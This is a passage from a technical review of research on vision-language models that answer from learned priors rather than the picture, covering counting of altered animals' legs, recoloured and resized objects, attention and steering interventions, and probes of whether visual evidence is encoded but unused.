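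Tools that crop and enlarge a picture could also help, but models often don't use them. Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could process images with Python. Its accuracy was 25.1%, compared with 23.2% without tools. It used the tools on only 29.7% of the questions, and got 51.6% of those right. Since the model chose when to use the tools, it may have used them on questions it was more likely to get right anyway. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) removed that choice in *Seeing What Is Actually There* by giving models ready-made crops and enlargements. These helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several open models or made them worse.

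Training a model to point at what it counts made a much larger difference. Moondream-2B, which has only 2 billion parameters, lists the coordinates of each object, and the researchers took the length of the list as its count. It counted the legs of altered animals correctly 74.4% of the time, against 2.1% for the five leading models. Two versions of another open model, Molmo, reached 83% and 90% on the animals when they pointed. A VLM can therefore find the extra legs, so the pictures themselves are unlikely to have caused the low scores. Pointing did not help everywhere, as Moondream-2B got none of the grids right.

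### Attention to the counted parts

*CounterCount* used region masks to identify the visual tokens for the counted parts, then compared how much attention the models paid to those tokens in correct and incorrect answers. It measured attention from the answer position and averaged it over all heads and layers. Average attention per relevant token was 35.2% higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 19.6% higher in Gemma-3-4B.

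This is a correlation, and the type of picture could explain part of it. The models had a higher bias rate when parts were missing, and a missing part may also leave less to attend to in the marked region. Attending to the right place also doesn't guarantee a correct count. When Vo and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its last layer attended strongly to all five rings of an altered Audi logo, but the model answered "four".

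The CounterCount researchers then increased the attention directly. An attention head turns raw scores into weights in the same way as a model turns logits into probabilities, so adding log α to the score of a token multiplies its weight by α before the weights are scaled to sum to one. Suppose the tokens of a dog's legs together receive 2% of a head's attention. With α = 3, their share becomes

(3 × 0.02) / (0.98 + 3 × 0.02) = 5.8%

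The researchers did this only in the 5, 7 or 10% of heads that most reliably attended to the marked region. In half of the settings they also blocked all the visual tokens outside that region. Accuracy rose in all fourteen open models, by an average of 3.3 points. The gains ranged from 0.9 points in Gemma-4-31B to 5.8 in Qwen3-VL-8B. The average bias rate fell by 4.0 points.

They take this as a sign that the models already have the evidence and underuse it, since the change adds no information. The gain is small compared with the 48-point gap between models and people. It also comes from the best of twelve settings for each model, chosen on the same images used to measure the gain, so it overstates what a setting fixed in advance would achieve. For seven of the fourteen models, the best setting blocked the rest of the picture, which also hides the object that triggers the prior, so some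 of the improvement may have the same cause as the improvement from blurring.

### Scale and models released since

Vo and colleagues found that larger open models relied more on their priors. The bias rate rose from 52.6% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 67.9% in the 72-billion-parameter version, and from 59.0% in the smaller Pixtral model to 72.3% in the larger one. Accuracy stayed between 12 and 17%. The researchers suggest that larger models have learned more of the associations that mislead them. In *CounterCount*, however, larger models were more accurate on counterfactual images and had lower bias rates in every open family except Gemma-3.

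One of Deng and colleagues' twenty tasks has 163 generated pictures of things like a lobster with one claw or a cat with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL scored 20.9% on this task with 7 billion parameters and 36.8% with 72 billion, though the larger model did no better than the smaller one on VLMBias. The effect of size therefore depends on the test, and VLMBias may not be the best guide for ordinary objects because it includes game boards and grids.

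Their benchmark also measures how well the same models count ordinary objects in photographs, with up to twenty objects per picture:

| Model | Ordinary objects | Objects with the wrong number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.1% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 90.7% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.0% | 48.5% |

Models that count up to twenty apples fairly well fail to count the legs of a three-legged cat, which supports the view that general counting ability is not the main limit. But the two tasks use different pictures, and the researchers don't report how many of the wrong answers gave the typical number of parts.

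The newest Gemini models in the test did much better on the altered objects, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 73.6% and Gemini 3 Flash 69.9%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to an architecture that gives priority to vision, but they didn't test that explanation. The models may also have benefited from familiar images, because a Gemini image generator made the pictures. Vo and colleagues found no sign of such an advantage in their set, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the typical answer for every animal that Gemini 2.0 Flash had drawn. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the lowest score of all models, 55.2%, when asked to count things that were not in the picture.

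Progress on VLMBias has been uneven. GPT-5 scored 30.7%, well above the 20.3% of o4-mini, the best of the five models originally tested. Most of the gain came from chess pieces, where GPT-5 was right 84.7% of the time. On animals with an extra leg, it scored only 4.8%. Grok-4 scored 17.7% overall. In Sun and colleagues' test, which covers counting and four other domains, GPT-5 scored 78.3% on original images and 46.7% on altered ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. The prompts in that test draw attention to the usual fact before asking about the picture, so its scores probably understate how the models would do with a neutral question.

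## Colour and size tests: recoloured and resized objects

VLMs that say a five-legged dog has four legs usually name the colour of a blue strawberry correctly. With colour, they mostly go wrong when asked about strawberries in general.

Most of the evidence comes from Visual CounterFact, the collection of recoloured and resized objects that Golovanevsky and colleagues built.

### Making the pictures

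The researchers needed objects with a colour that most people would name. They started from the McRae norms, a record of the features people list when they read an object's name, and kept the 190 objects for which at least 30% of participants had listed the same colour. GPT-4o then supplied typical colours for the categories of two standard image collections. After the researchers dropped categories with no usual colour, such as clothes, they had 622 objects.

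The researchers collected three pictures of each object on a white background from Google Images. GPT-4o scored the pictures on whether they showed the right object in the right colour and looked realistic, and the researchers kept the best one. Some objects had no usable picture, which left 575 objects, including 218 animals.

To choose a wrong colour, they asked LLaVA-Next, one of the models they later tested, what colour the object is. They picked at random from the five common colours to which it gave the lowest probability, and ruled out colours close to the original, such as orange for red. A segmentation program then outlined the object, and they changed only its hue, so a blue strawberry keeps the texture and shading of a red one.

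For the size pictures, GPT-4o estimated the height and width of each object, and the researchers paired objects whose height times width differed by at least a factor of ten. In the counterfactual version, the object that is smaller in real life appears larger, so a fly may be bigger than a strawberry. One object measures 250 by 250 pixels and the other 80 by 80. Both stand on the same dashed line so that the smaller one does not look farther away. The collection has 877 pairs, each in an ordinary and a reversed version.

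### "This" strawberry and "most" strawberries

Golovanevsky and colleagues asked three VLMs, each with about 7 billion parameters, a "this" question and a "most" question about every picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and attribute | "This", ordinary picture | "This", edited picture | "Most", ordinary picture | "Most", edited picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next, colour | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
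| Qwen2-VL, colour | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro, colour | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |
| LLaVA-Next, size | 89.9 | 82.2 | 89.5 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, size | 98.2 | 94.0 | 96.6 | 23.2 |

Recolouring the object lowered accuracy on the "this" questions by 0.4 to 4.2 percentage points. The models made almost as many errors on ordinary pictures, and most errors were disagreements about shade, such as gold versus orange, so very few can have come from the prior. Reversing the sizes lowered accuracy somewhat more, by 4 to 8 points.

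On the "most" questions, the edited pictures lowered colour accuracy by 40 to 46 points and size accuracy by even more. A size comparison has only two sensible answers, so Qwen2-VL must have followed the picture about three times out of four. A plausible reason is that VLM training pairs most questions with a picture that contains the answer, so a model learns to use the picture even when the question is not about it.

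The size pictures are more ambiguous than colour pictures such as the recoloured strawberry. A person could take a large fly next to a small strawberry as two pictures at different scales, despite the dashed line.

Counting gives the opposite result. In *CounterCount*, altering the number of parts lowered accuracy by 42 points on questions about the picture itself. *CounterCount* tested different and mostly newer models, which should do better, so model age can't explain why counting is so much harder.

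### Readings from layer to layer

Golovanevsky and colleagues also examined how the answer forms inside the network. They used the logit lens, which they call early decoding, to treat the model's intermediate state after a given layer as if it were the final one. This gives a probability for every word at that layer.

When LLaVA-Next received a recoloured picture and a "this" question, the visible colour was more probable than the typical colour by the middle layers and rarely fell behind after that. With a "most" question, the probability of the typical colour rose in the middle and late layers, but the visible colour overtook it near the end. The researchers conclude that the models start from the prior and the picture overrides it later.

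The counts support this best for LLaVA-Next. On the "most" questions about recoloured objects, the lead changed at least once in 58% of cases for LLaVA-Next, 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro. In the Janus-Pro cases where the lead changed, it went from the visible to the typical colour more often than the other way (0.69 against 0.50 times per case).

The logit lens can also mislead because training never requires the early layers to produce a state that the final step can decode. A low early probability for "blue" may mean only that the information is still in another form. Lietzow and colleagues have since run causal tests on attention heads using the same kind of conflict.

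### Steering towards the picture or the prior

Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal state to push its answers in one direction. To find such a vector, the researchers gave the model the same counterfactual picture with each of the two questions and compared its states at the last token:

s = average over all pictures of [ h("this") − h("most") ]

Here h is the model's state at one layer. The picture is the same both times, so the difference, s, reflects only the wording. Adding s should push the model towards the picture, and subtracting it should push the model towards the prior. For colour, adding s in four consecutive layers was enough to move answers towards the picture. Some of the other changes needed up to twelve layers.

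| Model | Colour, to the visible answer | Colour, to the typical answer | Size, to the visible answer | Size, to the typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |
| Average | 92.5% | 53.4% | 74.6% | 41.7% |

The often-quoted averages, 92.5% for colour and 74.6% for size, come from the preprint. In the version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, Golovanevsky and colleagues report 99.3% and 80.8%.

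These percentages cover only the questions the model got wrong without steering, so they don't show how many right answers the vector would make wrong. The researchers calculated the vectors from Visual CounterFact itself, so it's unclear how well they would work on other pictures. The headline figures are for pushing answers towards the picture, but the models' main failure on these pictures was following the picture when they should have ignored it. Correcting that failure means pushing towards the typical answer, which worked about half the time for colour and less often for size.

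Steering also shifted the models' attention toward the image. In LLaVA-Next, replacing "most" with "this" raised attention to the visual tokens by up to 13%, and the steering vector raised it by up to 40%. In Janus-Pro, however, the vector raised attention by only 2.4% on the size questions and still changed 71.4% of the answers, so extra attention to the image can't fully explain how steering works.

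### Why a colour may be stronger evidence than a count

The odds formula suggests that colour and counting differ because a picture may support a colour much more strongly than a count. If a blue banana fills a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches, 144 visual tokens can each supply "blue", and the model needs only one of them. A dog's fifth leg might cover five patches, and none of these supplies "five" on its own. The model has to find all the legs, keep them apart and count them.

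Earlier results fit this explanation. The models in *CounterCount* did worse as the number of parts grew, and LLaVA-OneVision had trouble counting even plain rectangles. But in two of the models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested, the visible colour had only a slim lead.

The prior could also be stronger for counts than for colours, since nearly every dog has four legs, while bananas are often green or brown. Overcoming prior odds of 100,000 to 1 takes evidence about 110 times as strong as overcoming odds of 900 to 1. Visual CounterFact offers some evidence against a weaker colour prior, because its wrong colours were among those that LLaVA-Next considered least likely. Researchers would have to measure both priors in the same model to settle the question.

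If the strength of the visual evidence matters, models should again report an object's typical colour when the image contains less colour information. They should also often report typical values for attributes such as weight, which no single image patch shows.

### Partly coloured drawings

Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, varied how much of each object was coloured. They searched for black-and-white outline drawings of the 493 objects in Visual CounterFact's current colour set and kept 220 clean ones. A program filled between 0 and 100% of each object with one colour, in small, randomly scattered squares. The colour was either typical of the object or one of the wrong colours from Visual CounterFact. Circles, triangles and other shapes with no typical colour served as a control.

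Five VLMs and 173 people answered questions such as "What color is the apple in the image?" about objects coloured to different extents. People answered similarly for typical colours, wrong colours and plain shapes. When a fifth of an object was coloured, about 70% of their answers were "white". With the same amount coloured, all five models named the colour for most objects if it was the typical one, although their answers for plain shapes resembled people's. When more than 55% of an object was coloured, both people and models nearly always named the colour.

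Four of the models gave the typical colour for 15 to 25% of the drawings that had no colour, while Claude Opus 4.6 and the human participants never did.

These results support the idea that models rely on the prior when the picture has little colour, but the drawings are an unusual test. Line drawings usually leave the colour open, so an outline of an apple doesn't depict a white apple, and "red" is not plainly wrong. People also chose between three buttons, one of them "white", whereas the models answered an open question.

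Nemitz and colleagues also asked people what share of an object's pixels must have a colour before the object counts as that colour. People who answered before the test said 60% on average, and those who answered afterwards said 52%. During the test, the first group switched from "white" to the colour at about 33%, and the second at about 26%. The researchers attribute the gap to people's tendency to overestimate coloured areas. Earlier work puts that error at 10 to 20 percentage points, which would explain most but not all of the gap.

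Models also broke their own rules more often on typically coloured objects than on plain shapes. Because the drawings of objects contain more lines than the shapes, the researchers compared pictures with similar amounts of non-white area. In these pictures, models followed their rules less often on the objects, by 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and up to 32 for Qwen3.5-9B. People followed their rules 2 points more often on the objects, but this difference was not statistically significant.

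Some models break their own rule even when they can judge the coloured area accurately. GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 both estimated the area accurately when asked, but at some fill levels GPT-5 mini followed its rule only about 40% of the time. In one example, with an apple that was 10% red, Claude Opus 4.6 set its threshold at 30%, estimated that 15 to 25% of the apple was red, described it as mostly white and then answered "red". The other three models overestimated the coloured area, which may explain some of their errors.

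The rules the models stated depended on the picture. Qwen3.5-9B gave a threshold of about 30% when shown an empty drawing and over 60% when shown a fully coloured one. This variation disappeared when the models had to state a rule before receiving the picture. A rule that a model states while it has the picture is therefore weak evidence of how it will judge the next picture.

Human colour vision also seems to draw on knowledge of objects, but the effect is much smaller. In *Memory modulates color appearance* (Hansen, Olkkonen and colleagues, 2006), 14 people adjusted photographs of seven kinds of fruit and vegetable until they looked grey. They made the banana slightly blue, so a truly grey banana looked slightly yellow to them. The average shift was 8% of the distance between grey and the typical colour, and plain discs showed no such shift. Witzel, Olkkonen and Gegenfurtner (2018), in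 *A Bayesian Model of the Memory Colour Effect*, predicted the approximate size of the shift by averaging the sensory signal and the remembered colour, with more weight on whichever was more precise. Their model did not explain why the effect is smaller for outline shapes than for photographs. *Top-down knowledge can affect perception when the input is ambiguous* notes that many researchers doubt the effect exists. Even if it is real, a shift of this size would not make a blue banana look yellow.

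### Different kinds of anomaly in one benchmark

Visual CounterFact and the counting tests use different pictures, models and questions, whereas *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts several kinds of anomaly into one test. It contains 300 pairs of generated pictures, each with an ordinary and a counterfactual version of the same scene, and people checked that the anomaly was obvious. A third of the pairs concern counts, such as a hand with six fingers, a third concern relations, such as a mouse hunting a cat, and a third concern attributes, including colour, material, temperature and physical state.

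Eight VLMs answered multiple-choice questions with four options, one of which was the typical answer. The table averages their results.

| Anomaly | Correct, ordinary pictures | Correct, counterfactual pictures | Bias rate | Typical share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 94% | 65% | 31% | 88% |
| Counts | 88% | 62% | 25% | 63% |
| Relations | 95% | 74% | 20% | 76% |

Attributes were hardly easier than counts, but the category mixes colours with properties that are hard to see. One question asks whether foam is light and airy or dense and heavy, and a picture gives only indirect evidence of density. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 did especially badly on temperature. The average for attributes is therefore a poor measure of performance on colour alone, and it may not contradict Visual CounterFact.

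The errors fit the explanation better. When the models got an attribute wrong, they nearly always chose the typical answer. But more than a third of their wrong counts were not the typical number, as one would expect if they were also bad at counting.

Chen and colleagues also asked yes/no questions. On altered pictures, the models did best on counts, with 79% correct against 72% for attributes. These scores are harder to interpret because the right answer to a typical question, such as "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?", is "yes" for the ordinary picture and "no" for the altered one. A model that tends to answer "no" when a question is confusing will therefore do well on the altered pictures. This may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% on altered counts but only 87% on ordinary ones.

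Some of the multiple-choice questions ask what is unusual about a picture even when nothing is, which may have lowered the scores on ordinary pictures.

Reasoning before answering raised multiple-choice accuracy on counterfactual pictures from 46% to 60% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and from 42% to 50% in the 8-billion-parameter version. It did not consistently change the kind of error the models made. In the smaller model, the share of errors that named the object's typical attribute rose from 79% to 89%.

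### Colour, size, weight and count in the same models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, kept colour separate from other attributes. They gathered 3,049 counterfactual pictures from existing collections, covering colour, size, weight, counts and settings, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. They asked six VLMs each question twice, once telling them to consider only the image and once telling them to ignore it. A model scored a point only if it favoured the visible answer the first time and the typical answer the second, so a model that always followed the picture would score zero.

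The average score was 14.7%. For colour and size, the models tended to follow the image even when told to ignore it. One model gave "red" as the usual colour of a watermelon's rind because the image showed a red one. For weight, counts and settings, the models tended to answer from prior knowledge even when told to consider only the image.

The contrast between size and weight supports the explanation based on the strength of the visual evidence. Both kinds of picture can show two whole objects, but relative size is directly visible, while the model has to infer from a balance scale that a pencil outweighs a basketball. Settings are a problem for a simple version of this explanation. A desert covers a large part of the picture, so area alone doesn't make the evidence strong enough. The prior may be unusually strong for the Eiffel Tower, since there is only one famous one and it stands in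 a city.

Li and colleagues also replaced each picture with a sentence that stated the same thing. When told to use the evidence, the models followed the sentence 73.9% of the time and the picture 45.7% of the time. They were equally good at ignoring either one. The explanation predicts this difference, because a sentence that says a dog has five legs supplies the number without the model having to count or infer it.

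The researchers then trained the models further on the pictures of unusual settings, using both instructions. The average score over all five kinds of question rose to 52.7%, and the colour score approached 80% although the training included no colour questions. Counts improved much less, and weight barely changed. If the models had only relied too heavily on the prior, learning to follow the picture should have helped counts about as much as colours. The smaller gain suggests that the models also had weaker evidence for the right number than for the right colour.

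In another experiment, however, Li and colleagues found that a VLM's last layer still contained information about an extra leg. They trained an image generator to redraw ordinary photographs from the visual tokens in that layer, then gave it the tokens for animals with an extra leg. In 93 to 98% of the redrawn pictures, the animal still had the wrong number of legs. The generator had never trained on such animals, so the extra leg must have come from the tokens. Yet the three VLMs that supplied the tokens scored close to zero when asked to count the legs.

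The tokens may therefore preserve the position of every leg without representing how many there are. A generator can redraw five legs without counting them, but a model has to count them to answer the question. Moondream-2B's success is consistent with this, since it counts legs by pointing at each one.

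## Whether the relevant image region is encoded and used

When a VLM reports four legs on a dog that has five, the vision encoder may have produced visual tokens with no information about the fifth leg, or the tokens may have contained that information and the language model didn't use it. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that these failures need different repairs. A better encoder helps when the information is missing from the tokens, but not when the language model doesn't use information it already has.

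The odds formula can't distinguish a failure to encode the image region from a failure to use it, because its visual term measures only how far the picture moved the answer. That term is near zero if the encoder missed the banana's blue color, and also if the color was in the tokens but never reached the answer position. Researchers have therefore either removed the evidence from the picture to see whether the answer changes, or searched the network's internal states for that evidence.

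### Erasing the object

POPE, a widely used test of whether VLMs invent objects, asks yes/no questions such as whether a photograph contains a baseball glove. Lan, Sun and colleagues (*Seeing without Looking*, 2026) took questions whose right answer was "yes" and removed the object from the image. They outlined it with a segmentation program, then blacked out either its exact pixels or the whole rectangle around it. For 117 pictures, they also used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one, and checked the results by hand. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

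| Model | Original picture | Object's pixels black | Rectangle black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

Blacking out an object's exact pixels leaves its silhouette, and a dog's silhouette on a lawn is fair evidence of a dog. The high numbers in that column are therefore weak evidence about whether the models use the picture. A black rectangle hides the outline too, but the object could still be behind it. When another object replaces the original, "yes" is plainly wrong, yet the models still gave that answer for 27 to 63% of the pictures.

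When the whole picture was black, six of seven models almost never answered "yes", so the question alone doesn't explain these answers. The rest of the scene must have led the models to report the glove, much as the surrounding cells led models to report the expected number in Vo and colleagues' grids.

Replacing the object also affected the models more often than their yes-or-no answers show. The lead of "yes" over "no" shrank in 87% of cases, and on average it fell from 4.56 logits (odds of about 96 to 1) to 1.05 (about 3 to 1). The new object thus weakened the wrong answer without reversing it. With no picture, the average lead was −0.14 logits.

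The result concerns objects that are absent from the image, whereas the blue banana is visible. A model that reports a missing glove because the image shows a baseball field may still correctly report the colour of a glove that is there.

In another experiment, Lan and colleagues deleted 75% of the visual tokens at random before the language model received them. Accuracy on POPE fell by only about 3% in two of the models. They caution that the encoder mixes information between patches, so the remaining tokens may still contain information from the deleted patches. This mixing also matters for any method that looks for evidence in particular tokens, because a token can contain information from patches other than its own.

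### Noise in place of the picture

Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, built ContraSense, a set of 4,698 multiple-choice questions about generated pictures that defy common sense, such as a black banana. They also generated ordinary pictures for comparison. A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers all six questions about it correctly. GPT-4.1 did best of eight models on the unusual pictures, scoring 60.0%, while people scored 96.0%. On the ordinary pictures, GPT-4.1 scored 86.1%.

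When every picture was replaced with random noise, the models still answered more than 95% of the questions in the ordinary set correctly on average, but they did far worse on the unusual set.

The comparison by Lin and colleagues shows that a model can score well on ordinary questions without a picture, so a high score on them is poor evidence that the model used one. It does not show that models ignore pictures when they have them. The comparison covers only one of the six question types, and the questions differ between the two sets. For an unusual picture, the model has to pick the description that matches what is odd about it. The ordinary questions test common sense, which a person could also apply without the picture.

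Accuracy without the picture depends mostly on how easy the questions are to guess. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 57 to 94% on 960 questions with the pictures and 49 to 60% without them. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tests six open models on several wordings of each question. On the original wording, they scored 40 to 69% with the picture and 5 to 9% without it. The 95% in ContraSense therefore reflects how easy its ordinary questions are to guess, and is not an estimate of how often VLMs answer without looking.

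### Blurring the part that matters

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, compared what the encoder registers with what the answer reflects. A program found the region of the picture that a question was about and blurred only that region. Zhang then measured how far the probabilities of the next word moved:

sensitivity = Σ p(w) log [ p(w) / p_blurred(w) ]

The sum runs over all words w, and a value below 0.05 counts as insensitive. If the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 80% and the probability of "no" rises by the same amount, the sensitivity is 0.037, so a noticeable change can fall below the threshold. By this measure, six VLMs were insensitive on 40 to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and the test set. When the whole picture was blurred, Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive on only 6% of a sample of 200 questions.

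For 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive, Zhang trained a probe (a small classifier) on the output of each model's vision encoder to detect whether the picture was blurred. The probes were right 72 to 79% of the time, but the models' top answer changed on only 2 to 11% of the questions. Zhang concludes that the encoders capture the change but the language models don't pass it on.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that the models encode the relevant image region but don't use it. Zhang subtracts the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. But a probe that guesses is right half the time, so the gap would be about 0.4 to 0.5 even if the encoders had captured nothing. The questions were also selected because Qwen3-VL-8B's output barely changed on them, so its low rate of changed answers follows from the selection. The rates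 for the other five models, 6 to 11%, are more informative.

An answer that doesn't change when a region is blurred can still be correct, because a blurred dog can still be recognized as a dog. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B had an error rate of 10.5% on the fifth of questions where its answers were least sensitive to blurring, and made no errors on the most sensitive fifth. On a harder test of visual details, the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% on the least sensitive fifth and 25% on the most sensitive. Insensitivity to one region is therefore an unreliable sign of error. Detecting that an image is blurred also doesn't show that a model has encoded a specific attribute, such as the color of a blue banana.

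### Ranking words at each visual token

Veikherman and colleagues looked for the answer itself, using a method called VELens that works on photographs in which people have marked each object's position and labelled its attributes. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about colour, material and shape in about 6,000 such photographs. A typical question was "What is the color of the traffic light?", with eleven colours to choose from in random order. LLaVA got 39.2% of the questions wrong.

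Suppose the photograph contains a yellow car. VELens then proceeds as follows:

1. It selects the visual tokens whose patches lie inside the box around the car.
2. At every layer, it applies the logit lens to each of these tokens, which ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly the token favours each word.
3. It gives each token a score, the share of other colour words that rank below "yellow". If "yellow" beats eight of the ten other colours, the score is 0.8, even if hundreds of unrelated words rank higher.
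4. It averages the scores over the tokens in the box, which leaves one number per layer.
5. A probe, trained on labelled photographs, takes these numbers and decides whether the tokens support "yellow".

The visual tokens come before the question in the sequence, so these rankings depend only on the picture, not on the word "car" in the question.

Another probe tests whether the model connects the word "car" with the right part of the picture. The most accurate version compares attention from the word to tokens inside the box with attention to tokens outside it. Veikherman and colleagues count the evidence as encoded only if both probes are positive.

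The combined test had an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. This area is roughly the chance that the test ranks a random case with the attribute above a random case without it. Shape was the hardest attribute to detect. The researchers suggest this is because a small patch can show that a table is red or wooden, but not that it is round. The same reasoning applies more strongly to counts, which VELens could not handle without a way to group tokens into separate objects.

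Both probes were positive for 84.4% of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen's. By this estimate, most errors happen even though the network has encoded both the object and its correct attribute.

### Allowing for an imperfect probe

A probe can miss evidence or find it where there is none. To limit the damage, Veikherman and colleagues added moderate noise to the pixels inside the object's box, so that the evidence was weaker but the right answer still recognisable, and ran the probes again. They prove that, under one assumption,

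share of errors with encoded evidence ≥ 1 − (misses on the original pictures / misses on the noisy pictures)

where a miss is an error for which the probes find no evidence.

In 1,000 errors by LLaVA, the probes find evidence in 844 and none in 156. The published lower bound of 77.5% implies that they find none in about 693 once the pictures are noisy. The calculation assumes that when the evidence is truly absent, the probes find none at least as often as they do on the noisy pictures. If the evidence is absent in N of the original 1,000 errors, the probes therefore find none in at least 0.693 × N of them. That number can't exceed 156, so N is at most 225, and at least 775 of the errors (77.5%) had the evidence. The same calculation gives at least 61.0% for Qwen.

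The upper bound uses pictures with a blurred background, which makes the object stand out. In LLaVA, blurring raised detection only from 86.5% to 88.8% of the errors, so the bound is close to 97% and rules out very little.

The lower bound for LLaVA is not guaranteed if the probes wrongly found evidence in more than about 31% of the clear pictures that lack it. The probes' good overall accuracy makes such a high error rate less likely, but the rate can't be checked directly because nobody knows which pictures lack the evidence.

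Veikherman and colleagues therefore tried to make the models use what the probes had found. At every layer, they multiplied each question word's weight on tokens inside the object's box by about 7.4, much as *CounterCount* did for counted parts. The change corrected 25.2% of the errors for which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the other errors. It also made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong.

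The doubled correction rate is good support for the distinction between missing and unused evidence. But three quarters of the errors with encoded evidence remained even when the model attended to the right place. The probes may also have missed usable evidence in some of the 12%.

### What a probe cannot show

Probes suggest that vision language models (VLMs) can encode visual evidence without using it. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that simple classifiers, given the output of two VLMs' encoders, could solve tasks that the full models often failed, such as deciding whether two circles overlap. Vo and colleagues later reported similar evidence from a classifier for four-legged and five-legged mammals.

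These classifiers learned their one task from labelled examples, whereas the language model did not and may be unable to extract the same information from the tokens. "Unused" evidence therefore includes both evidence the model could have used and evidence in a form it can't use. VELens reduces this problem by interpreting the tokens through the model's own output vocabulary, but it still needs a trained classifier to combine the layers.

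A probe may also rely on something that merely accompanies the evidence. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites a finding by Liao and colleagues that probes can overstate how far a VLM relies on a picture unless researchers also remove the picture. VELens passes a test of this kind. As noise on the object rose from 0 to 90%, the probes' detection rate among LLaVA's errors fell from 86.5% to 10.4%, so they depend on the pixels.

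However, an object's colour in ordinary photographs is often its typical one. A visual token that represents a banana might rank "yellow" above the other colours because the network associates bananas with yellow, whether or not the token contains any information about colour. Heavy noise hides the banana along with its colour, so adding noise can't distinguish this association from encoded colour. Recolouring the banana blue could, but Veikherman and colleagues did not recolour any objects. Their 84.4% is also a share of all attribute errors, including ordinary confusions between orange and brown.

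The evidence from recoloured objects supports the same conclusion, though. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared each model's internal states for the recoloured and ordinary versions of an object. The difference was almost as large when the model gave the typical colour as when it gave the visible one.

### Testing the case against the prior

Zhang and colleagues argue in *When Visual Signals Mislead* that a VLM's prior is mostly not the cause when the model attributes false properties to objects. Their framework, VISOR, relies on a grey-square score, which is how much the model favours "yes" over "no" without the real picture. This score barely predicted the false answers across the 10,791 questions. A classifier that used only this score was right on 58.5 to 59.0% of the questions, compared with 57.9% for always predicting the more common outcome.

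The visual signal that they contrast with it is the full score with the picture, so its sign is the answer. Two invented cases show why it can't identify the cause:

| Score with grey square | Score with picture | Effect of the picture | Answer | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | −2 | yes | The prior, which the picture only weakened |
| −2 | +1 | +3 | yes | The picture, which overcame a correct prior |

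The visual signal is +1 in both cases. To compare the prior with the picture, Zhang and colleagues would have had to correlate the errors with the difference between the scores, which is the picture's contribution in their formula.

They also examine 278 cases about colour in which the model answered "yes" with the grey square and "no" with the real picture. None ended in a false "yes", which they take as confirmation that the picture changes the model's answer. But this result was guaranteed, because they selected only cases in which the model answered "no" with the real picture. The cases show that a picture can reverse the prior, but not how often it fails to. Measuring that would require counting the questions that stayed at "yes" with the real picture.

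The weak correlation for the grey-square score does not have this flaw, but a correlation only reflects differences between questions. If a model were equally biased towards "yes" on every question, the bias would cause errors but would not predict which questions the model got wrong.

The evidence is strongest for material. Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly answered "yes" to 44% of the questions about rubber, 42% of those about paper and 26% of those about leather. Yet the average grey-square score for these words did not favour "yes" in any of the three models, so the picture must have moved many answers in the wrong direction. Methods that subtract the prior from the score can't correct such errors, because there is no lean towards "yes" to subtract. The rate for steel was 45%, but 18 of the 20 objects that the model wrongly called steel were visibly metallic. Without those disputed labels, the rate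 was 4.5%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the material errors to a weak signal. For each of 46 words, they divided the average score by the standard deviation of the scores. This ratio had a rank correlation of −0.92 with the rate of false answers. Much of that correlation is arithmetic, because the rate is the share of the same scores that are above zero. If the scores follow a bell curve around a negative average, a ratio of 2 gives about 2% false answers and a ratio of 0.5 gives about 31%, whatever the cause.

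Two of their other experiments avoid this circularity and also support the idea that the visual signal is weak. A probe trained on the correct answers at layer 28 of Qwen's 36 layers cut false answers about material by 10.8 points, although it raised missed materials by 5.6 points. Some information about the material was therefore present at that layer but did not reach the answer. Training a small addition to the vision encoder for each of six troublesome words cut the average rate of false answers for those words from 38.1% to 23.9%, whereas changing the language model's layers had not helped. This suggests that the visual tokens contained too little information about these materials, or contained it in a poor form.

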